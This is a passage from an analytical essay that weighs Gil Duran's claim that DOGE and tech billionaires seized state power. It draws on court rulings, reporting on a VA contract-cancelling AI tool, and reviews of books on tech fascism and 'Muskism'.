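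The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. It valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, a total of more than $37 billion, but some were worth as little as $35,000. The correct figures were available in public databases. In another case, the model found none of the relevant details, treated the contract as administrative support, and marked it "munchable." The contract was for maintaining ceiling lifts, which hospital staff use to move patients safely.

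Better software would have avoided many of these mistakes, but others came from the instructions, which told the model to spare "direct patient care" without explaining what a hospital needs in order to provide it. The only clarifications of past errors that ProPublica found in the instructions dealt with cases where the model had flagged too few contracts. Lavingia thought a DOGE colleague had probably complained that an earlier version was not aggressive enough.

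By every account, people made the final decisions. Lavingia said that he gave his list to VA employees, who corrected the wrong values, and that no contract ended without human review. "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says," he told ProPublica. The department said that its contracting experts and senior staff reviewed each cancellation several times. ProPublica found that at least two dozen of the flagged contracts were later cancelled, including one to maintain a gene sequencing device used in cancer research. This doesn't prove that the tool caused those cancellations, since the VA had ended nearly 600 contracts in all.

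But the human review was hard to inspect. VA employees said they couldn't see who had made the final decisions. Before Lavingia arrived, they sometimes had only hours to defend a contract, in no more than 255 characters. Salvaggio expected officials to hide behind the machine, but here the code was easier to inspect than the officials' decisions. Lavingia put his code online with Musk's approval, while the department withheld its list of cancelled contracts from members of Congress who asked for it. ProPublica reported that Senators Richard Blumenthal and Angus King then asked the VA's inspector general to investigate.

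### Starlink, Palantir and the courts

By June 2025, when Musk fell out with Trump, Duran was more worried about data. He wrote in The Nerd Reich that DOGE had spent months "siphoning up untold amounts of sensitive federal data" and had turned Musk's own AI loose on government databases. The first claim has considerable support. For the second, Reuters cited one unnamed source who said DOGE was heavily using Grok, the chatbot from Musk's AI company, but Reuters could not establish how DOGE was using it.

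Duran's next concern was Starlink, the satellite internet service that Musk's SpaceX owns. Joseph Menn of the Washington Post, citing three unnamed people, had reported that in February DOGE representatives put a Starlink terminal on the roof of the Eisenhower Executive Office Building, beside the White House. Nobody told the managers of White House communications in advance, and they had no way to monitor the connection for leaks or break-ins. If the sources were right, this was a serious lapse, though they described a risk rather than a breach. Duran asked whether the system had exposed anything sensitive and answered that "we don't know".

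Duran was less careful about Palantir, which Thiel helped to found. He wrote that Trump was working with it on "a massive surveillance database" and compared the deal to a future San Francisco that Yarvin had once imagined, where everyone is constantly watched. In support, he quoted a New York Times headline saying that Trump had tapped Palantir to compile data on Americans. The headline doesn't show that surveillance was the purpose, though pooling records does make surveillance easier.

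The administration had an ordinary reason to link its records, which was to find fraud. Musk said in February 2025 that government databases "don't talk to each other" and that this was the biggest opening for fraud, according to Rogelberg (2026) in Fortune. According to a Washington Post report excerpted in EPIC's *DOGE’s grab of personal data stokes privacy and security fears* (2025), several lawyers who opposed DOGE accepted that looking for fraud and waste could be a valid reason for access. They also thought that feeding data to AI might be legal if the programs were in-house and closely guarded.

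The fullest judgment so far concerns the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which holds records on tens of millions of federal employees, retirees and job applicants. Unions sued in February 2025. That June, Judge Denise Cote called OPM's sharing of records with DOGE "a breach of law and of trust", as FedScoop reported, and blocked DOGE's access while the case went on. On 20 October 2026 she ruled that OPM had violated the Privacy Act of 1974's limits on disclosing personal records and its requirement that agencies keep them secure. Trujillo (2026), in *Victory! Court Rules OPM Data Disclosure to DOGE Is Unlawful*, quotes her finding that nothing in the record showed a modernization agenda had prompted such rapid and sweeping access. Trujillo works for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which represents the plaintiffs.

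The government had argued that the people with access were OPM employees who needed the data to modernise its systems. By July 2026 it was also arguing that no DOGE agent still had access and that OPM had found no sign that anyone had extracted the plaintiffs' data, according to The Dispute Index's *OPM's DOGE data access broke the Privacy Act, judge rules* (2026). Cote wrote that the defendants "barely defend" the legality of what they did, but she ruled for the government on a separate claim that DOGE had acted beyond its legal powers (ultra vires). She has not yet decided on a remedy. The plaintiffs want DOGE's agents to delete any copies they still hold, according to Federal News Network's *OPM unlawfully let DOGE access sensitive federal employee data, judge rules* (2026).

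DOGE did better in the dispute over Social Security data, which the Supreme Court let it use in June 2025, according to Fox News. But that dispute continues because a Maryland judge has refused to close an inquiry into allegations that DOGE flouted her earlier orders to stop using the data, according to Law360's *Gov't Arg. For DOGE Access Stay Is 'Red Herring,' Judge Says*.

These cases strongly support Duran's claim of unlawful access at OPM. They also count against part of Salvaggio's forecast, which assumed that working in a legal grey area would keep judges from intervening. Cote even made the government name 16 DOGE agents whose identities it wanted to keep sealed, Bloomberg Government reported in *DOGE Workers Must Be Named in Data Access Lawsuit, Judge Orders* (2026). But the courts were slow. DOGE's agents had the OPM records for months before the first injunction, and the final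 ruling on legality came 20 months after the unions sued.

### Competence and control

Duran repeats two arguments together from Salvaggio's essay. One is that no AI system is suited to governing, so failure is inevitable. The VA tool seemed to confirm this within weeks, but it used models that were already dated in 2025 and gave them only a few pages at a time. The far more capable models of late 2026 can read a whole contract and look up its value, so the $34 million mistakes are weak evidence of what AI would do now. Better models make the final collapse in Salvaggio's sequence less likely, but they also make the second step easier, because an agency can more convincingly replace people with software that works.

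Salvaggio expected the technology to keep improving and advised critics not to argue about its limits. "Ask who controls them," he wrote of the machines, a question that matters however well they work. A flawless version of the VA tool would still have applied a definition of waste that a few DOGE staff had written in a hurry. Similarly, Lawfare said in 2025 that AI analysis could save the government hundreds of millions of dollars, but that DOGE's use of it at the Education Department was probably illegal.

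Trump won an election, and a president who tells an agency to review its contracts with software hasn't taken anything from the voters. Civil servants are unelected too. This answers Salvaggio's broadest claim, that automation replaces the voice of voters, except where the law gives a decision to someone else. Winning an election doesn't allow a president to set aside the Privacy Act or move Congress's spending decisions into a program. The OPM ruling shows the first kind of overreach. None of the reports from the agencies shows an automated system making spending decisions in place of Congress, which was Salvaggio's own test of a completed coup.

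Federal agencies have kept adopting AI since DOGE faded. In October 2026, Federal News Network reported that Army Cyber Command was building an "agentic workforce", meaning AI programs that carry out tasks with some independence. Disputes over federal databases have also continued. On 4 September 2026, in *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security*, the D.C. Circuit appeals court refused to suspend a ruling against the department's upgraded system for checking citizenship. The Supreme Court then let the department bring the system back before the midterm elections, according to Law360's *Supreme Court Revives DHS Voter Citizenship Database*.

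Duran warned in June 2025 that someone quiet and professional would be more dangerous in Musk's place. The citizenship database fits that warning quite well, since a permanent department runs it without DOGE's showmanship. It fits his larger claim about tech billionaires less well, because the people deciding what to do with the tools and data in these cases were mostly officials who answered to Trump. Companies do supply the models, but GSAi used several of them so that the agency would not depend on one vendor.

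## Whether DOGE was a seizure of state power

Duran's largest claim, about a seizure of power, needs more support than a Privacy Act ruling, because officials who answer to an elected president can break the law without anyone having taken the government away from him. He has put the claim in several ways. In April 2025, the KQED radio programme *Is 'The Nerd Reich' Taking Over the Government?* introduced him as arguing that Musk, Thiel and others were following a playbook for taking down institutions and seizing power. Two months later he called Musk Trump's "co-president". On Fresh Air in August 2026 he said one could see the tech industry's alliance with Trump as an attempt to "take over an existing government and turn it to their purposes".

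Together these statements describe an unelected executive who takes control of agencies, staff and computer systems for private ends, disregarding Congress and the courts. This differs from a coup, which removes the people who lawfully hold power, usually by force. The Podbean summary of an interview with Duran contrasts "tanks in the streets" with the quieter capture he has in mind. Such a takeover also goes further than regulatory capture, in which an industry wins over the agency that polices it but leaves the agency's officials and legal powers in place.

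A seizure of power is hardest to distinguish from a president delegating his own authority. One test is whether the president can end the arrangement. If he can regain control by dismissing an adviser, the adviser hasn't taken over the government. Another test is whether the authority was the president's to delegate. Congress controls spending, so he can't delegate that power. A seizure could therefore mean that Musk took power from Trump, or that Trump and Musk together took it from Congress. Duran's talk of a CEO-dictator suggests the first, but the evidence for the second is much stronger.

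### The defence of DOGE

Musk and Ramaswamy (2024), in *The DOGE Plan to Reform Government*, argued that the civil service had already seized power. Their article appeared in the Wall Street Journal on 20 November, two months before DOGE existed. They wrote that unelected officials make most of the government's rules and many of its spending decisions, and consider themselves immune from firing. On this view, DOGE would return power to the elected president.

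Under the plan, lawyers in the agencies, "aided by advanced technology", would first look for rules that went beyond what Congress had authorized, relying on two Supreme Court decisions. *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) requires clear permission from Congress for rules on major economic or political questions, and *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) ended the courts' practice of deferring to agencies' readings of the law. Trump would then pause enforcement of these rules and begin repealing them. Fewer rules would need fewer staff, so agencies would cut jobs through layoffs, early retirement and severance pay. Musk and Ramaswamy also wanted everyone in the office five days a week, and said they would welcome the resignations that followed.

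In this scheme Trump makes the decisions and his two advisers are "outside volunteers", which is delegation. He had also announced it openly. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Picks Musk, Ramaswamy for Government Efficiency Effort* (2024) quotes his promise that the two men would "dismantle Government Bureaucracy". A publicly announced project with an end date is hard to describe as a secret takeover.

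The article is weaker on Congress, which wrote the civil service's job protections into law. Musk and Ramaswamy also proposed cutting more than $500 billion a year in spending that Congress had not authorized or had not intended, but Congress often keeps funding a programme after its formal authorization has lapsed, and that money is still lawful. They acknowledged that the Impoundment Control Act of 1974 stops a president from withholding funds, but predicted that the Supreme Court would probably side with Trump against the act. Expecting to win a lawsuit does not give anyone permission to act before winning it.

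*What Musk and Ramaswamy Don't Get*, published in Notice & Comment, agrees with the two men that the government had become rigid and slow and needed radical change, but argues that they had a "bad mental model" of the cause and wrongly blamed the number of civil servants. The article is a respectable defence of DOGE as planned, but DOGE turned out quite different. Musk became a government employee, and his teams went after staff, contracts and data without waiting for a long legal review of regulations.

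Wink offered a different defence in *It's not a Musk coup, it's arrogance and founder blindness*, a column for The Philadelphia Inquirer. He saw Musk as a brilliant engineer who misunderstands democracy and who appeared to be overriding the House and Senate, but was not leading a takeover. This is a good objection to the word "coup", which implies that Musk meant to overthrow something. But arrogance can do the same damage as a deliberate plan, and Wink concedes that Musk disregarded Congress, which is a large part of what Duran accuses him of.

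### Savings, jobs and aid

Musk lowered his promised savings from $2 trillion to $1 trillion, and in June 2025 the economics website Econlib put the actual savings at less than a fifth of the lower target. Even DOGE's own final figure is only about 11 percent of the original promise. DOGE failed as an efficiency drive by the standard Musk set. That makes its methods harder to defend by pointing to the results, but it doesn't show that DOGE was a seizure of state power.

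The effect on the workforce was much larger. Scott Kupor, the federal personnel chief, said in November 2025 that about 317,000 people had left the government that year and 68,000 had joined. The host of Fresh Air told Duran that DOGE "fires hundreds of thousands of federal workers". That overstates the firings, since most of those who left had resigned or retired, many under a buyout offer. Still, many people will take a buyout if they expect to lose their job anyway.

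DOGE had control inside the agencies. The Jackpot's *Inside the DOGE Succession Drama Elon Musk Left Behind* reports that Musk's deputy Steve Davis phoned agencies and demanded that they give DOGE's engineers unrestricted access to data and systems. Once in place, the engineers often heard from DOGE only when Davis sent them an instruction or meeting invitation on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. An agency head would have had trouble supervising people who took their orders this way.

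The best example of power taken from Congress is the U.S. Agency for International Development (USAID), which ran most American foreign aid. Congress had established it by law as an independent agency. DOGE helped dismantle it in early 2025, and on 1 July the State Department took over what was left. If the president and an adviser can close an agency that Congress created, then Congress has lost some of its power, whether or not the agency was any good.

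Judges disagreed about whether DOGE's actions were Musk's own or the president's. In March 2025 Theodore Chuang, a federal judge in Maryland, found that Musk had probably violated the Constitution by exercising the powers of a senior official without holding such an office. Ten days later an appeals court put that ruling on hold because it thought Musk had probably been an adviser carrying out the president's policy. In July the Supreme Court let the administration go ahead with plans for mass layoffs, without deciding whether any particular plan was legal. Together with Judge Cote's rejection of the claim that DOGE exceeded its powers at OPM, the appeals court and Supreme Court decisions favour the view that Trump delegated power to Musk over the view that Musk seized it. They don't establish that Trump had the authority to delegate all of that power.

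Duran's most serious charge is that the aid cuts caused deaths. In June 2025 The Nerd Reich cited Brooke Nichols, a mathematical disease modeller at Boston University, who estimated that the cuts had already killed as many as 300,000 people, mostly women and children. Nichols modelled how many more people would die without the programmes that lost money, such as HIV treatment and child nutrition, rather than counting individual deaths. Her total depends on how completely the services stopped and how much of the funding other donors replaced. By August 2026 Duran was citing predictions of "millions" of preventable deaths, which need even more assumptions because they cover future years.

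The uncertainty is no reason to think the true number of deaths is small, and the deaths are a reason to condemn the policy. But responsibility for them goes well beyond Musk, whose "wanton cuts" Duran blames. Trump ordered a freeze on foreign aid on his first day, and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, was USAID's acting head while it closed.

Private ends are the hardest part of the definition to prove. In a piece published by Harvard's Ash Center, the political scientist Allison Stanger argued that putting federal data into Grok would give Musk an unparalleled ability to predict economic shifts and model how people vote. That would be alarming, but her argument doesn't show that he did it. Stanger also suspects a coordinated strategy because DOGE shares its name with a cryptocurrency and Trump launched his own cryptocurrency. Musk's liking for internet jokes is a simpler explanation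 for the name.

Musk also lost the policy fights he cared about, though a "co-president" should have been able to win at least one of them. According to Econlib, he opposed Trump's big budget bill and, less openly, the trade war, but Trump went ahead with both. UnHerd (2025) predicted that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's tariffs would matter far more than anything DOGE did, because Lutnick knew how to speak in Trump's world and Musk didn't.

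### Musk's break with Trump

Trump and Musk appeared friendly at an Oval Office farewell at the end of May 2025. Within days they were insulting each other in public, and Trump wrote that the easiest way to save billions would be to cancel Musk's subsidies and contracts. If Musk had seized the government, he could have used that power then, but he had no way to stay in office or stop the bill. Mounk wrote in *The End of Silicon Politics* that Trump "gave Musk unprecedented powers" over the bureaucracy in return for his money and praise. The word "gave" fits what happened next, since Trump was able to end the arrangement and Musk left.

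Duran had predicted the quarrel. In December 2024 he called Musk a "ticking time bomb" and saw "a high possibility this all goes very wrong at some point". He later described this as an educated guess based on Musk's biographies.

Duran's next forecast was wrong. When Musk said in April 2025 that he would return to Tesla, Duran called this "a blatant lie" in The Nerd Reich's *Elon Musk, JD Vance, and the Onward March of Tech Fascism* and wrote that "Musk isn't going anywhere". He reasoned that nobody gives up the kind of power Musk had bought, and that men who ignore the law would ignore the 130-day limit on Musk's job. Musk left government about a month later. The mistake matters because the forecast followed directly from the idea that Musk had bought control of the state. Duran hedged by adding that Musk would keep his influence through allies and surveillance systems, but the subheading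 was "No, Elon Musk isn't leaving government". Duran's essay on the break in June doesn't mention the forecast.

In that June essay Duran called Musk "only a symbol and symptom". He wrote that the project would carry on and that a more dangerous successor, "diplomatic, focused, quiet, and loyal", would probably rename DOGE. Nobody took over Musk's role on a similar scale, and DOGE kept its name until it expired. According to The Jackpot, the most prominent member of Musk's team to remain was Joe Gebbia, a co-founder of Airbnb. He comes closest to the quiet successor Duran had imagined. But Musk advised his staff as he left to decentralize and work with Cabinet secretaries, which would put them back under Senate-confirmed officials.

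Duran's other forecasts from that month had mixed results. He expected big wins in Congress for crypto and AI companies. Trump signed a law favourable to the crypto industry in July 2025, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ban on state AI regulation that much of the AI industry wanted. Duran also pointed to a push for "freedom cities", new cities on federal land with their own rules. In August 2026 he told Fresh Air that little had come of them and that Trump was running out of time.

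Duran was probably right that Musk had enough money to buy his way back into favour. Barrett says observers expect Musk to spend about a third of his 2024 total on the midterms. That would show that he hadn't left politics, and that he was behaving like other large donors, who have to pay again at every election because they don't control the result.

The trouble with Duran's thesis is that almost any outcome seems to support it. He took Musk's firings as a sign that the plan was working, and Musk's falling-out with Trump as a sign that it was entering "a dangerous and more serious phase". He told Fresh Air that Thiel had bought a $12 million mansion in Argentina, and that billionaires might flee abroad if Trump failed to go "full authoritarian". He thus treats even their leaving the country as evidence of an attempted takeover, because he reads it as fear of being held to account.

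Duran can fairly reply that a movement may survive the loss of one member. But if Musk was only a symptom, his months in power are weaker evidence for the movement than Duran claimed in February 2025. Duran's thesis would lose support if nobody inherited Musk's powers, if Trump or Congress repeatedly overruled the tech right on things it cared about, or if the tech right's companies lost their hold on government business. The first has largely happened, and the second has happened several times. There is little sign that the companies are losing their hold, which is the best reason not to dismiss Duran altogether.

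### Tech fascism

By the time Duran's book came out, his argument depended less on Musk. Hendrix (2026) remarked that the book starts by almost moving Musk out of the centre. At a September 2026 event recorded in Hendrix's *Gil Durán Maps the Rise of the 'Nerd Reich'*, Duran said the book was about "a cult of apocalyptic billionaires" who think they are destined to end democracy, with crypto and AI as their weapons. He calls the cult's politics tech fascism.

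The book bases its definition of tech fascism on Mussolini, who "sought to bundle every institution of Italian society under unified state authority". The Italian word *fascio* means "bundle", and Duran writes that tech fascism "bundles powerful technologies … toward authoritarian goals". The reviewer in Compact called this an "etymological red herring" and asked whether other kinds of regime also bundle things. He recommended George Orwell's 1944 advice to use the word "fascism" with some care and not as a swearword.

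The reviewer is right. A phone company bundles technologies, and only the words "authoritarian goals" keep it out of Duran's definition of fascism. Even with those words, the definition would cover any dictatorship with advanced computers. It leaves out most of what historians associate with fascism, such as a mass movement, a cult of the nation and organized political violence. It is also awkward to apply to DOGE, because Mussolini wanted everything inside the state, while Musk was trying to make the state smaller and Thiel's favourite book predicted its collapse.

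Duran gave Troy a better account in October 2026. He said that classical fascism promised a return to mythical greatness, while the tech version promises acceleration into a mythical future. This at least identifies something particular about these men, though Italian fascism also had admirers of speed and machines. But it describes how they talk, and a person can talk about a glorious future without wanting a dictatorship. When Duran explained Yarvin's ideas to the historian Heather Cox Richardson in 2025, he said they sounded like tech fascism or "at the very least, very severe authoritarianism". The second label is easier to defend, and it's enough for nearly everything he wants to argue about Yarvin.

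Others use the harsher language too. Duran got the title *The Nerd Reich* from someone in the crypto business, who told him that people there had been calling the group this for years.

Most reviewers liked the book. Tanguay's review in the California Review of Books, *The Nerd Reich*, praised its "considerable research and incisive writing". One of the five reviews excerpted on Book Marks says there is "not a lot of original reporting" but values the way Duran assembles the work of others. Another reviewer grew hopeful while reading because voters could still reject the billionaires' plans, which implies that any seizure of power is incomplete. The Bulwark's review was negative. Duran objected that its author was a fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank with ties to Thiel's network that his book examines, and the magazine added a note saying it should have disclosed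 the connection. Duran was right to want the disclosure, but it doesn't answer the review's criticisms.

Barrett found the book mostly about Thiel and wanted much less about *The Sovereign Individual*. Because of that emphasis, Duran offers little theory of Musk, who had far more direct control over the agencies than Thiel did.

### Muskism

The title of Slobodian and Tarnoff's *Muskism* is modelled on Fordism, scholars' name for the system of mass production and mass consumption they saw in Henry Ford's factories. In the podcast *Elon Musk Is Reinventing Capitalism* (Bateman, Tarnoff and Slobodian, 2026), Tarnoff defines Muskism as "the promise of sovereignty through technology". Musk offers countries and individuals greater self-reliance in an unstable world through his satellites, rockets and other systems, but they come to depend on him by using them.

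SpaceX is the clearest case. Slobodian said that it provides almost all of the American government's launch capacity and more than half of the world's. Its Starlink network has over 10,000 satellites, and by his account Musk crippled a Ukrainian offensive in late 2022 by turning the service off. A country that uses Starlink to fight a war gains an ability that Musk can take away. In a passage quoted by Compact, the book says that a man who owns the infrastructure "doesn't need to run a government to shape geopolitics".

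Slobodian says DOGE resembled a private equity firm cutting costs at a failing company, with young staff slashing one budget line after another. He says it was also, less visibly, joining up databases, digitizing paper records and automating work, which made it easier to find people for deportation. Tarnoff argues that this kind of project strengthens the state by private means, so describing it only as an attack on government is incomplete. Slobodian adds that federal agencies are now building xAI's products into their everyday systems.

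This theory explains the break with Trump better than Duran's does. If Musk's power came from his office, he should have lost most of it in June 2025. The theory that it came from his rockets implies that Trump could remove him from government and still need him, which is roughly what happened. Trump threatened the contracts, yet in September 2026 Barrett still described SpaceX as running much of the American space and satellite programme. The theory is also easier to test, because dependence on Musk would fall if rival companies won a large share of the launches.

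This account also has gaps. It doesn't explain why Musk, if he doesn't need to govern, spent months trying to and badly damaged Tesla's reputation in the process. Slobodian and Tarnoff don't really answer this, because they say they are less interested in why he does things than in what he represents. Bateman also said that Musk's admirers would call the whole story a success, since he built things that governments needed and couldn't make as cheaply. Tarnoff accepted that SpaceX had cut the cost of reaching orbit by more than 90 percent. A supplier that wins customers with a better product hasn't seized anything from them, even if they later regret having no alternative.

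Governments can also push back against tech companies. Tarnoff reads the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic, over who sets the terms for using AI in war, as an attempt by the state to regain the upper hand over a supplier. Bateman wondered whether a future left-wing president might use DOGE's methods. Slobodian thought that would be a terrible idea because the concentration of power was itself the problem. If any president could use these methods, DOGE did more to increase the power of the presidency than to give Musk control of the government.
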